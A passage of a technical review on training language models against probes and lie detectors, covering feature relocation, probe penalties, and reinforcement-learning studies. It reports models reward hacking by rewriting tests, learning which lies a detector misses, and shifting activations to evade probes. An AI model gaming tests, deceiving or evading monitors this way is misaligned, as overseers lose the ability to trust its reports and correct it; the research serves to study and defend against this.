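Suppose the next layer computes Wh. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that for any invertible matrix D, one can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ without changing the output, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. A D that swaps the two coordinates moves the concept, and a D that multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 shrinks it. Shifting the concept also requires changing the next layer's constant.

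Cain tried this on a small trained network that recognizes handwritten digits. The change altered none of the network's predictions and moved no output score by more than about 0.000015, but it changed the cosine similarity between pairs of activations by 0.13 on average.

The old probe, applied to Dh, computes w·Dh = (Dᵀw)·h, so it now reads a different direction of the original space. A new probe with weights (D⁻¹)ᵀw gives every input the same score as before. A refitted linear probe can therefore always recover a feature after this kind of relocation.

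Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a partial converse. If two models give the same output scores on every input, their final-layer activations must be related by an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the output layer has biases. An approximate version covers models that nearly agree. The theorem assumes that the activations span the whole space and that every direction in that space affects the output scores. The toy model violates both conditions because it has a spare coordinate. When the conditions hold, training that preserves a model's output scores cannot stop a refitted linear probe from reading a last-layer feature that was linearly readable before. Wehner and Fritz's probe reads layer 20 of 34, and the layers above it are nonlinear, so the theorem does not guarantee this at layer 20.

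A real transformer allows fewer changes of coordinates than "any invertible matrix". *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) cautions that nonlinearities applied to each entry separately, biases and LayerNorm, a common normalization step, all depend on the choice of coordinates. An ordinary hidden layer usually allows only the reordering and rescaling of units described earlier, but these are enough to produce the moved and shrunk versions.

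The residual stream, the vector that every transformer block reads from and adds to, allows much more freedom, because the whole vector can be rotated without changing the model's output. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on this. The weights that write to the stream apply the rotation, and the weights that read from it apply the reverse. RMSNorm, a simpler normalization step than LayerNorm, still works because it divides a vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the reading weights cancel the rotation before it reaches the nonlinearity, and that models with LayerNorm can be rewritten to allow rotation too. However, all the weights that read from the stream must apply the reverse rotation. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirmed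 numerically that a rotation without this compensating change alters the function.

### What gradient descent does with it

All of this concerns which relocations exist. Whether training finds one is a separate matter, and the toy model already shows a gap. Give it trainable weights a and d that write c into the two coordinates, and trainable output weights u and v, so that h = (ac, dc) and y = (ua + vd)c. It starts at a = u = 1 and d = v = 0. Let the task loss be ½(y − c)², so that the task rewards deception. For c = 1 the gradients are:

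- for a: (y − 1)u + 2λp(1 − p)
- for d: (y − 1)v
- for u: (y − 1)a
- for v: (y − 1)d

At the start y is 1, so only the penalty acts, and it lowers a. Then y drops below 1, and the task loss raises u to compensate. With a small λ and small steps, the model drifts toward the shrunk version. It never reaches the moved version, because the gradient for d is proportional to v, the gradient for v is proportional to d, and both d and v start at zero. If v starts at 0.01 instead, as random initial weights would make likely, d begins to grow as soon as y drops below 1, and part of the concept moves into the second coordinate.

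The model can also move smoothly from the original version to the moved one. If the concept rotates by an angle θ, so that h = (c cos θ, c sin θ), and the output weights rotate to match, the output stays at c and the task loss never rises. The score falls from 0.73 to 0.68 at 30 degrees, 0.50 at 60 and 0.27 at 90, and the penalty falls with it. However, the penalty's slope is zero at exactly zero degrees, so something has to push the model off the starting point.

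Versions with identical outputs also respond differently to further training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) works this out for a product of two weight matrices, where one factor is multiplied by k and the other is divided by k. After one small step, the product changes by −η(k²U + k⁻²V), where η is the step size and U and V are the contributions of the two factors at k = 1. In the toy model U and V are equal, so tenfold shrinking (k = 10) multiplies the response to a given output error by about 50. A step size that suited the original can make the shrunk model unstable. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, also discourages shrinking, which raises u² + a² from 2 to 100.01, but it doesn't discourage moving the concept, which leaves the sum at 2.

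### Telling removal, relocation and drift apart

A low score on the training probe has several possible explanations, and testers need four measurements to tell them apart: the rate of the unwanted behavior, measured from outputs without a probe, and the accuracies of the training probe, a held-out probe and a refitted probe on labeled examples. The training and held-out probes should keep their original cutoffs, because testers can detect the shrunk and shifted cases from accuracy at a fixed cutoff but not from the AUC.

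| What happened | Unwanted behavior | Training probe | Held-out probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of the feature | Stops | Falls to chance | Falls to chance | At chance |
| Relocation | Continues | Falls sharply | Falls less, if it reads another direction | High |
| Drift | Continues | Falls somewhat | Falls about as much | High |
| Behavior unlearned, feature kept | Stops | High | High | High |

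The bottom row is often the best result for a developer, because the model has stopped deceiving and an auditor can still recognize deception if it returns. Testers have to supply their own examples of the feature to fill in this row or the top one, because the trained model no longer produces them.

Relocation and drift are hard to tell apart, and a held-out probe only sometimes helps. In the toy model, a held-out probe with w = (2, 2) gives the concept 0.73 both before and after the move, which reveals the relocation. A held-out probe with w = (2, 0) misses it because its score falls along with the training probe's. A control run with the same training but λ = 0 is a better guide, since any fall in the probe's score there is drift. In Wehner and Fritz's run without a probe, the held-out AUC ended at 0.87, so a fall to about that level in a penalized run would be weak evidence of relocation.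 Drift looks small in Wu and Tang's setting, where the directions for three concepts kept a cosine of at least 0.99 with the originals after reinforcement learning without a penalty, whether or not the model could hack. However, cosine ignores length and position, so this rules out turning but not shrinking or shifting.

In a fifth and most worrying pattern, the behavior continues even though a refitted linear probe performs at chance. The model may then have re-encoded the feature in a form that no linear probe can read.

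### The cost of re-encoding

In the toy model, we can judge how dangerous a penalty is by comparing the losses from three outcomes. Let T be the task loss from giving up the unwanted behavior, and K the loss from re-encoding the concept, whether through task loss, weight decay or damage to other abilities. Leaving everything alone gives a loss of 0.73λ, relocating the concept gives K + 0.27λ, and giving up the behavior gives T + 0.27λ. The penalty has an effect if the smaller of K and T is below 0.46λ, and the behavior goes away only if T is the smaller. Raising λ makes a change more likely but doesn't affect whether K or T is smaller.

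This reasoning underlies Nanda's view that a penalty needs to be robust only relative to the alternative. As he puts it, "gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance". But the comparison covers only end points, and the frozen second coordinate above shows that gradient descent can be unable to reach an end point with low loss.

Wu and Tang's runs without a penalty show how much T can vary. At first, their models rewrote the tests with checks that their own code could not pass. After about 10 steps they mostly went back to attempting the problems, and after about 25 they returned to hacking, now replacing the tests with print statements that could not fail. When Wu and Tang swapped the hard problems for easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but the weaker Llama model still returned to hacking. They also capped the number of correct solutions that could count toward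 each update, and the lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to hacking. The pull toward the hack therefore depended on how much reward the models got from honest solutions. A developer can lower T by choosing problems that the model is able to solve, without changing the probe.

K is harder to estimate. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay in favor of training on internals, argues that K is very low on the loss route. A behavior such as reward hacking probably involves circuits throughout the model, but the probe reads a single direction, and gradient descent can rotate one direction much faster than it can rebuild the circuits. The residual-stream results weaken this argument a little, because everything that reads the feature also has to adjust.

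Nanda's essay illustrates the reward route with a hypothetical 32 attempts, of which an accurate probe flags 16 as hacks. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so reinforcing them mostly reinforces honesty. Reinforcement learning can only select among differences already present in the attempts, and few of those differences come from probe errors. A commenter disagreed, expecting that differentiating through a probe would probably break only that probe, whereas evasion learned by reinforcement would carry over to other probes. Nanda replied that he did not know how easily a probe breaks and would rather see the experiments.

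The 32-attempt argument is convincing for the first updates but weakens as training succeeds, because the flagged hacks disappear and missed hacks make up a growing share of those that remain. With Wu and Tang's rewards, a missed hack earns 3.5 and an honest failure earns 0.5. If the model cannot solve a problem and a group of attempts contains a single missed hack, training reinforces that attempt most.

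## Experiments that penalize a probe's score

The toy model shows that a penalty can lower a probe's score without changing behavior, but not how often this happens in practice. Wehner and Fritz tested their two training methods, the loss penalty and the probe-ranked preference pairs, on Gemma-3-1B with one random seed. After training, they had the model reply to 100 new toxic comments and used a text classifier to count the toxic replies. Before training, the share of toxic replies was 0.22 in the fine-tuning runs and 0.23 in the preference runs.

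| Training | Toxic share | Training-probe AUC | Held-out AUC | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes in turn | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Pairs ranked by a text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Pairs ranked by one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
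| Pairs ranked by ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

### A frozen probe in the loss

Fine-tuning on toxic comments made the model more toxic, and the penalty prevented little of the increase. The share of toxic replies was 0.38 without the penalty and 0.35 with it, but a share of 0.35 measured on 100 replies has a standard error of almost 0.05. A preliminary sweep gave 0.40 without the penalty and 0.37 with ten probes, which is the same gap, but repeating a run with the same settings changed the result by nearly as much.

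The same sweep raised λ from 1 to 1,000. As λ rose, the toxic share was 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.34 with ten probes taking turns, and 0.36, 0.42, 0.39 and 0.38 with their scores averaged. A penalty that discouraged toxic writing should have more effect when it is a thousand times stronger. The flat response makes more sense if the model lowered the score early through some easy change, because a penalty on p has almost no gradient once p is near zero.

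Every comment in the training set was toxic, so the penalty didn't require the model to treat toxic and harmless text differently. The model could have satisfied it by shifting all the activations at layer 20 by the same amount. Wehner and Fritz suspect something similar happened, with the scores falling while the order of the examples stayed nearly the same. That would explain why the training probes lost only 0.016 to 0.032 of AUC and why refitted probes did as well as in the run without a penalty. AUC can't confirm this explanation, though, because a constant shift leaves it unchanged.

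*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) observed such a shift directly in larger models. The researchers used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B edited to stop refusing requests. At each of 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and each token of its answers added max(0, 1 + z) to the loss, where z = w·h + b is the probe's output before conversion to a probability. The loss is zero when every z is −1 or lower. With frozen probes, the loss reached zero, but the answers to harmful requests still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much an answer would help someone do harm.

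The average z fell for both harmful and harmless text, so the harmful text crossed the probe's fixed boundary, but the two groups stayed well separated. This is the case shown in the shifted row of the toy model. Linear probes refitted to the trained models had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. The penalty made the original probe ineffective but did not remove the behavior or the feature. Harmfulness fell substantially only in runs that kept updating the probe.

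### Penalizing the use of a concept

Researchers working on image classifiers have instead tried to stop a network's answer from depending on an irrelevant feature, even if the network still represents that feature. For example, if most of the horse photographs in a training set carry the same watermark, the classifier might learn to recognize the watermark instead of the horse.

The starting point is a concept activation vector, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced. It is the weight vector of a linear probe fitted to images with a concept, such as stripes, and random images without it. *Concept Distillation* (2023) uses it to measure how much the network relies on the concept. If g is the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to h, and v is the concept direction, the added term is

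L_C = |g·v| / (‖g‖ ‖v‖),

and the total loss is L_task + λL_C. The term is zero when a small step along v leaves the loss unchanged. Without the absolute value, training could push the dependence past zero and create the opposite bias. Replacing L_C with 1 − L_C makes the network rely on the concept more.

Using the right direction matters even more for this penalty than for a detector. *From Hope to Safety* (2023), which penalizes gradients in a similar way, warns that the direction that best separates two groups doesn't always point from one group to the other. For instance, let h = (c + n, n), where c is the concept and n is noise. A classifier can cancel the noise by computing h₁ − h₂, so its direction is (1, −1), although the concept affects only the first entry. If the network's output is h₁ + h₂, its gradient is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, −1), so the penalty is zero even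 though the output depends on c. With the difference of means, (1, 0), the penalty would be 0.71. The paper therefore recommends computing the direction from the correlation between activations and labels, which for yes-or-no labels gives a direction proportional to the difference of means.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises taking all the examples used to find the direction from one class, such as horses with and without the watermark. If most of the watermarked images show horses and most of the others don't, the direction captures both the watermark and horses, so the penalty also discourages the network from recognizing horses.

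Moving a concept to a different direction can also defeat a penalty on the concept's use. In the toy model's moved version, the output depends only on the second coordinate, so its gradient is perpendicular to the old concept direction and L_C is zero. *Deep Concept Removal* (2023) instead penalizes the length of the concept vector, because an activation without the concept should give a vector of zero. The paper notes that scaling down the whole representation can also shrink the vector, as in the toy model's shrunk version.

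### Preference pairs and a puzzling comparison

All three preference runs reduced toxicity. Training on the text classifier's rankings reduced it more than training on the probes' rankings, but this result is hard to interpret because the same classifier also graded the final replies. Surprisingly, toxicity was easier to read from the model's internals after training on probe-ranked pairs than after training on classifier-ranked ones. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer replies with low probe scores favors keeping the features that distinguish those replies, while training on a text classifier's choices does not.

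The two runs probably do not differ in this way. The DPO loss never included the probe's scores, and in both sets the paired replies differed in toxicity, so telling them apart should have required similar features.

A simpler explanation is that the probe rows show no damage because training put no optimization pressure on the probe. The probe had scored only the base model's replies, so high AUCs are expected and are little evidence of whether a feature survives a penalty.

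This account doesn't explain why readability fell in the classifier run, but neither does evasion, since that run didn't train against a probe. Drift or chance might explain it, given how few toxic replies were left. If the AUCs were computed from the 11 toxic replies in the test, a value of 0.770 has a standard error of about 0.09 and is about one and a half standard errors from the one-probe run's 0.926. The ten-probe run's AUC is further away, but with one seed there is no way to know how much these figures vary between runs. A fair comparison would stop the runs at the same toxicity and test the probes on a common, larger set of toxic texts.

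### A probe inside a reward model

In an earlier experiment, training could not change the readout at all. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a probe for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to the activations of a reward model, the separate network that scores a language model's answers. The new reward was R − λS, where R is the original reward and S is the probe's output before conversion to a probability. They chose λ so that λS varied about three-quarters as much between answers as R did.

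In the first of the four contrast datasets, the sycophantic answer always agreed with the user, so a probe fitted to that dataset alone would have penalized agreement even when the user was right. A second dataset therefore counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

The researchers used the new reward to select the best of up to 32 comments that OpenChat-3.5 wrote on a poem, but they did not train a model on this reward. To measure sycophancy, they told OpenChat-3.5 that the user liked or disliked the poem and had GPT-4 judge how much this changed the tone of the feedback. With a reward model called UltraRM, choosing from more comments made the selected feedback more sycophantic under the original reward and less sycophantic under the penalized one. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, choosing from more comments reduced sycophancy even under the original reward,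 and the penalty reduced it further.

Because no weights changed, the feature could not drift or relocate. The only remaining risk was that selection would favor comments whose sycophancy the probe missed, and selecting among 32 candidates applies only mild pressure in that direction compared with hundreds of training steps. The experiment shows that the probe carried useful information about sycophancy, but not what happens when a model adapts to the probe.

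### Reinforcement learning on live activations

Two studies from 2026 do train the model, on rewards that include a probe's reading of its current activations, and both use many seeds. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, had Qwen3-8B solve programming problems in up to three turns. The model could edit the tests as well as its solution, and its instructions told it to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". It earned 1 if the visible tests passed, minus λ times the probe score. A GPT-5.4 judge labeled the passing solutions as honest or cheating, so the measure of success didn't depend on the probe. One series of runs, with 16 seeds per setting, gave these results on held-out problems:

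| λ | Cheating, share of passing solutions | Honest passes, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The reward explains most of this pattern. A cheating solution that passes earns 1 − λ if the probe gives it a score of 1, and an honest failure with a probe score of 0 earns 0. Cheating therefore earns more than failing honestly at λ = 0.5, the same at λ = 1, and less above that. The strength of the penalty mattered here but not in Wehner and Fritz's sweep, probably because a reward acts on what the model writes, whereas their loss penalty acted on how the model represented comments written by someone else.

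Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got much worse results from a similar idea in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B with ten seeds per setting, also on programming problems where the model could overwrite the tests. When they subtracted a fixed penalty each time the probe's score passed a cutoff, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models finished slightly worse at solving problems than when they started.

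The studies trained their probes on different data. Jiang and colleagues used a large collection of labeled attempts by the same model in the same environments, including failed attempts at cheating. Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on other kinds of data. A probe they trained on outputs from their own environment suppressed hacking well. In a separate test, which rewarded the model for writing detailed biographies, the probe detected 68 percent of the fabrications in its training data but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

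The kind of mistake a probe makes matters as well as the number. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that was wrong at random 10 percent of the time, and it worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A hack in their environment receives a reward of 3.5 and the penalty is 3, so if a monitor catches nine hacks in ten, the average reward for hacking is 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35 percent of the time and averages 1.55, or 1.25 after false alarms, which is still more than hacking. A real probe tends to miss the same kinds of answer each time, so hacks of those kinds still receive the full 3.5.

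To test whether training had changed the model's encoding of text as well as its wording, the researchers gave the same text to the trained model and the base model and compared the probe's scores. In the runs with the standard probe, the trained model's activations scored 0.24 lower on average (95 percent interval 0.12 to 0.37). The reward sends no gradient through the probe, so no term in the update pushes activations toward lower scores on the same text, but training on low-scoring answers evidently can have this side effect. Ordinary drift is an unlikely cause, because scores on identical text didn't shift when the researchers discarded flagged attempts instead of penalizing them, although the model also learned to hack in some of those runs.

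The shift also depended on the seed. The probe from their own environment was trained on three earlier runs. Repeating those three runs with the penalty produced no hacking and no shift. On seven new seeds, penalizing the same probe's score still suppressed hacking, but scores on identical text fell by 0.32. A model that behaves well can therefore score lower on the same text, and an experiment with a single seed could have found either result.

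Heavier penalties suppressed hacking more reliably but could also harm performance. When the penalty was proportional to the probe score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention they tried eliminated hacking without some loss of performance. Other researchers have trained models specifically to defeat monitors, and these models sometimes succeed.

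### What these designs can tell apart

All of these behaviors leave evidence in the output, so the researchers could tell whether the behavior had improved, as in Jiang and colleagues' runs with strong penalties, or only the probe's score had fallen, as in the frozen-probe runs on Llama and Mistral. In the language-model experiments where probes were refitted after a loss penalty, a linear probe could still detect the feature. Comparing two models on identical text shows whether the encoding changed or only the wording.

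Held-out probes have been tested less rigorously. In one of Jiang and colleagues' comparison runs, the penalty came from a text detector, and cheating returned to 46 percent of passing training attempts. Their activation probe, which played no part in the training, flagged 96 percent of the cheating. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a probe in reserve, but it doesn't show that an activation probe still detects cheating after a model is trained against another activation probe.

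None of these measurements distinguishes recognizing a property from being disposed to act on it. A refitted probe's high AUC shows only that the model can still recognize toxic or harmful content. After one run in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, for example, a refitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless dessert recipe. Wehner and Fritz likewise say they cannot determine whether preference training ended the model's toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the replies. The problem is worse for deception, because the only evidence that a penalty worked might come from the activations it was applied to.

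## Rewards and labels read from a frozen copy of the model

Wong and colleagues found that a model's activations can shift toward lower probe scores even when no gradient passes through the probe. Reading a frozen copy takes away any benefit from such a shift. For a reply y that the trained model writes to a prompt x, the probe computes

p₀(x, y) = s(w·h₀(x, y) + b),

where h₀ is the frozen copy's activation. Training can change nothing on the right-hand side except the wording of y. The moved, shrunk and shifted versions of the toy model all behave exactly like the original, so a frozen copy would give all of them the original's score.

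The model can still improve its score by writing text that the frozen copy misjudges. Every reward model has this weakness, but people can at least look for evidence of it in the replies.

However, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model that wrote it believes, and the frozen copy can judge this only from its own knowledge and the surrounding text. If training teaches the model a new fact, the frozen copy may not detect a lie about it. The design is therefore much better suited to falsehoods that a well-informed reader could catch than to hidden motives.

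Researchers have used frozen copies both to label data before preference learning starts and to score replies throughout reinforcement learning.

### A lie detector that helps the labelers

Labelers who cannot recognize a lie may prefer it to an unwelcome truth, and a model trained on their preferences then learns to lie. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied their scheme SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector). Cheap labelers judge most replies, but any reply that a lie detector flags goes to an expensive labeler who can tell truth from lies.

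For the experiment, the researchers built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 simulated conversations. Each contains several background facts given to an AI assistant, a user's question, and two possible replies, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful reply describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies that anything happened and mentions how fast the app is growing.

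The detector was a logistic regression on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted to 5 percent of the examples. No human labelers took part. Cundy and Gleave assigned a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie, and turned the rewards into choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(lie preferred) = e^(R_lie) / (e^(R_lie) + e^(R_truth)).

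The simulated labelers prefer an undetected lie to the truth with probability e²/(e² + e) = 0.73, and a detected lie to the truth with probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e) = 0.12. The paper's text gives 5 percent for the detected lie, which does not follow from its formula. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of the study from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, correctly states that the labelers choose the truth over a detected lie 88 percent of the time.

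Cundy and Gleave did not use the detector again after labeling. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies to get a reference model. They then either ran DPO directly on the labeled pairs, or trained a reward model on the pairs and ran GRPO against it.

These rewards do not remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the detector catches a share t of all lies. A model that lies without regard to the detector gets an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which is less than the honest model's 1 whenever t is above one third. But a model that tells only the lies the detector misses gets 2, however good the detector is. If a model lies often even though t is well above one third, it has probably learned which lies the detector misses.

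That happened under GRPO. Three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts with GPT-4o as the judge of deception, give an idea of the range:

| Training | Share of lies the detector caught | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across all the runs, GRPO produced models that lied in more than 85 percent of replies when the detector caught less than about 70 to 75 percent of lies. At a detection rate of 57 percent, indiscriminate lying would earn only 0.29, so the second model in the table was not lying indiscriminately. Almost all its replies scored below the detector's cutoff. DPO kept deception under 25 percent at realistic detection rates, but this is a modest result because the original Llama model already gave deceptive replies to only 22 percent of the prompts, often where the background facts said that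 someone was forcing the assistant to lie.

### Why exploration matters

GRPO and DPO started from the same labeled pairs and the same reference model, so the difference between them must come from how they use the data. Under GRPO, the model writes eight replies to each prompt and the reward model scores all of them. If one reply is a lie of the kind the detector tends to miss, it scores higher than the other seven, and training makes similar replies more probable. The next group of eight contains more such replies, with new variations for the reward model to rank. The model never interacts with the detector, but it learns which kinds of lies the detector misses through the reward model, which learned them from the labels.

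DPO has no such loop. It trains on one fixed pair of replies for each prompt, both written in advance by other models, so it gets no feedback on how a slightly different lie would have scored. The training data does reflect how often labelers preferred the lie, which is a share of 0.73 − 0.61t on average. Cundy and Gleave found that deception under DPO rose gradually as detection got worse, much closer to a straight line like this than to GRPO's sudden jump. Generally weaker optimization might explain part of the gap, since DPO usually does somewhat worse than methods that train on the model's own replies, but Cundy and Gleave point out that the usual difference is much smaller than this one.

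The reward model also helps explain why a good detector helps so much. If there are 60,000 deceptive replies, a detector that catches 70 percent leaves 18,000 undetected for the reward model to learn from, while one that catches 99 percent leaves 600. To measure the effect, Cundy and Gleave trained a second kind of reward model directly on the true rewards. It recognized about 55 percent of undetected lies when the detection rate was 70 percent, about 35 percent when it was 88 percent, and almost none near 100 percent. As the detection rate rose from 70 to 88 percent, the trained models' deception fell from about 90 percent to about 25 percent. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's weaker recognition alone can account for so large a drop.

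A model trained with a very good detector is thus honest largely because the reward model was trained on too few successful lies to learn what they look like. Lying undetected still earns the most reward. Consistent with this, the better-informed reward model made deception more common at a given detection rate. According to an appendix, models became honest at about 75 percent detection with this reward model and about 60 percent with the ordinary one, but the main text gives 70 to 75 percent for the ordinary one. A more capable reward model might learn from even the 600 examples.

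### What the KL penalty does here

In the toy model, the KL penalty favored moving the feature away from the detector over becoming honest. When the detector reads a frozen copy, the model being trained can evade it only by writing different text, which the KL penalty discourages if that text is improbable under the reference model.

*Avoiding AI Deception* reports that with a mediocre detector, one with a detection rate of about 68 percent, raising the KL coefficient β from 0 to 0.5 lowered GRPO's deception rate from a peak of 95 percent to as little as 25 percent. At a detection rate of about 90 percent, β mattered much less, and under DPO it made no significant difference. Very weak KL penalties also produced repetitive, formulaic replies, which a person reading the outputs would notice.

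A KL penalty pulls the model toward the reference model, so it protects honesty only as far as the reference model is honest. Cundy and Gleave are also concerned that developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller KL coefficients. The penalty works by keeping the model close to its starting point, which makes it hard to combine with training that aims to change the model a great deal.

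Even the models that learned to evade the detector could still be distinguished from honest ones. Many of the lies told by the model trained at 57 percent detection scored below the cutoff but well above truthful replies, so a lower cutoff would have caught them, though it would also have flagged more honest replies. This is consistent with the labels, which recorded only whether a reply was flagged and so gave the model no incentive to push a lie's score far below the cutoff. A reward proportional to p₀ would keep rewarding lower scores and might not leave this gap between lies and truthful replies.

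### Larger models

Scale could have helped or hurt this method, because larger models represent deception more clearly, which improves detectors, but larger reward models can also learn a detector's blind spots from fewer examples. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested five Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL coefficient during training to hold the divergence near 0.15 in every run, since models of different sizes diverge by different amounts under a fixed coefficient.

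When the detector caught 99 percent of lies, undetected deception fell from 34 percent of replies in the 1B Llama model to 14 percent in the 405B model. The 405B figure comes from a single seed, but the downward trend across the Llama models remained significant without that model at detection rates of 80 percent or more. The Qwen models showed a similar trend at detection rates of 90 and 99 percent, but no significant trend at 70 percent or below.

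The detector's 99 percent detection rate was measured on the lies in the dataset, not on those the trained model later wrote, so it is consistent with 14 percent of replies being both deceptive and undetected. The evaluation also counted a lie as detected only if its score exceeded 0.999, a cutoff that caught about 80 percent of lies in Cundy and Gleave's data. In addition, the judge was now instructed to count leaving out important details as deception. For these reasons, the 14 percent is not comparable with the 8 percent in the table above.

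The improvement with scale probably owes more to larger models starting out more honest than to better detection. The larger reference models lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the KL limit kept the trained models close to them. This compensated for the larger reward models being more likely to score undetected lies above honest replies at detection rates of 80 percent and below. In a regression across runs, the reward model's preference and the reference model's deception had roughly equal influence on the final result. Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that this analysis is observational. If it is right, the favorable trend depends on larger models continuing to start out more honest.

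They also checked whether reading from the frozen copy had hidden a change in the trained models. For an 8B and a 70B Llama model, they refitted the probe to the trained model's own activations, and the measured rates of undetected deception changed by no more than the variation between seeds.

### Detectors fitted to the wrong text

A developer who has no labeled lies for the task at hand must fit the detector to some other dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried two. MASK contains 1,000 examples in which instructions put varying pressure on a model to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple factual statements, half of them false. They set each detector's cutoff so that it caught 90 percent of the lies in DolusChat, then counted how many honest replies it flagged by mistake:

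| Detector fitted to | Honest Llama replies flagged | Honest Qwen replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

The trained models were about as honest as before, so the harm is the added cost of labeling. Out of 60,000 truthful replies, the Llama detector would send 180 to expensive labelers when fitted to DolusChat and 8,400 when fitted to TrueFalseFacts. For Qwen, the number could rise from 1,140 to about 40,000, which is most of the truthful replies.

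That matters because the scheme exists to save labels, and it saved fewer in the original experiment than it appears to have. Half of the replies there were lies, so a detector with 80 percent detection and 1 percent false positives used 54,600 expensive labels for 120,000 replies, including the labels needed to train it. By Cundy and Gleave's formula, the same number of random checks would have given lying an average reward of 0.64 (the paper prints −0.29, an arithmetic slip), compared with −0.4 with the detector. Honesty earns 1, so it would have earned more than lying either way. The detector matters more when lies are rarer. If one reply in ten were a lie, the scheme would use about 40,700 labels by their formula. The same number of random checks would give lying an average reward of 0.98, almost the same as honesty, while the detector would still hold it at −0.4.

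A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, needs no expensive labelers once the detector exists, and gives every flagged reply a reward of −1 whether or not it is true. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this worked about as well as the full scheme, with 10 to 20 percent undetected deception at detection rates of 90 percent or more. It still worked with a detector from MASK that flagged about half of an 8B model's honest replies. But in Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, one model trained this way at 95 percent detection lied far more than models from neighboring runs. They suspect that the false positives gave the reward model extra information about how the detector works.

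A mismatch can also arise within a single task. Frontier models wrote the DolusChat replies, which were short and clean, but a developer would often prefer to train on replies the model wrote itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore had the Llama models answer the DolusChat prompts both truthfully and deceptively, asking for deception where necessary, and kept the pairs that a judge model confirmed. A detector fitted to the pre-written replies did badly on these. In the 8B model, it flagged more than half of the truthful replies at high detection rates. Adding self-written replies to the detector's training data fixed most of the problem. In the 70B model, false positives were then about as low as in the original setup for detection rates up to 90 percent.

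DolusChat limits all of these experiments because every lie in it contradicts facts in the conversation, so anyone who reads the whole conversation can find the lie. FAR.AI concedes in its account of the scaling study that monitors reading only the text would outperform probes here. Hollinsworth and colleagues want to test settings where the relevant facts are hidden from such monitors. If those facts are available only to the trained model, a frozen copy will lack them too.

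### Rewards for correcting false claims

In Goodfire's work, the reward at every step comes from the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues wanted Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims, or hallucinations, in long factual answers. They used about 20,000 questions from fields such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the checkable claims in Gemma's answers, looked them up on the web and labeled each one as supported or hallucinated. The researchers then trained four probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. These probes are slightly more complex than linear probes because each learns how much weight to give each token in a passage.

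Two of the probes find the errors. The first marks where each claim begins and ends, and the second estimates whether the claim is false, with an AUC of 0.94 on validation data. When the second probe flags a claim, the model receives a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct what it wrote. In one case, Gemma had written that the baseball player Babe Ruth won 12 World Series titles, and the trained model corrected the number to 7.

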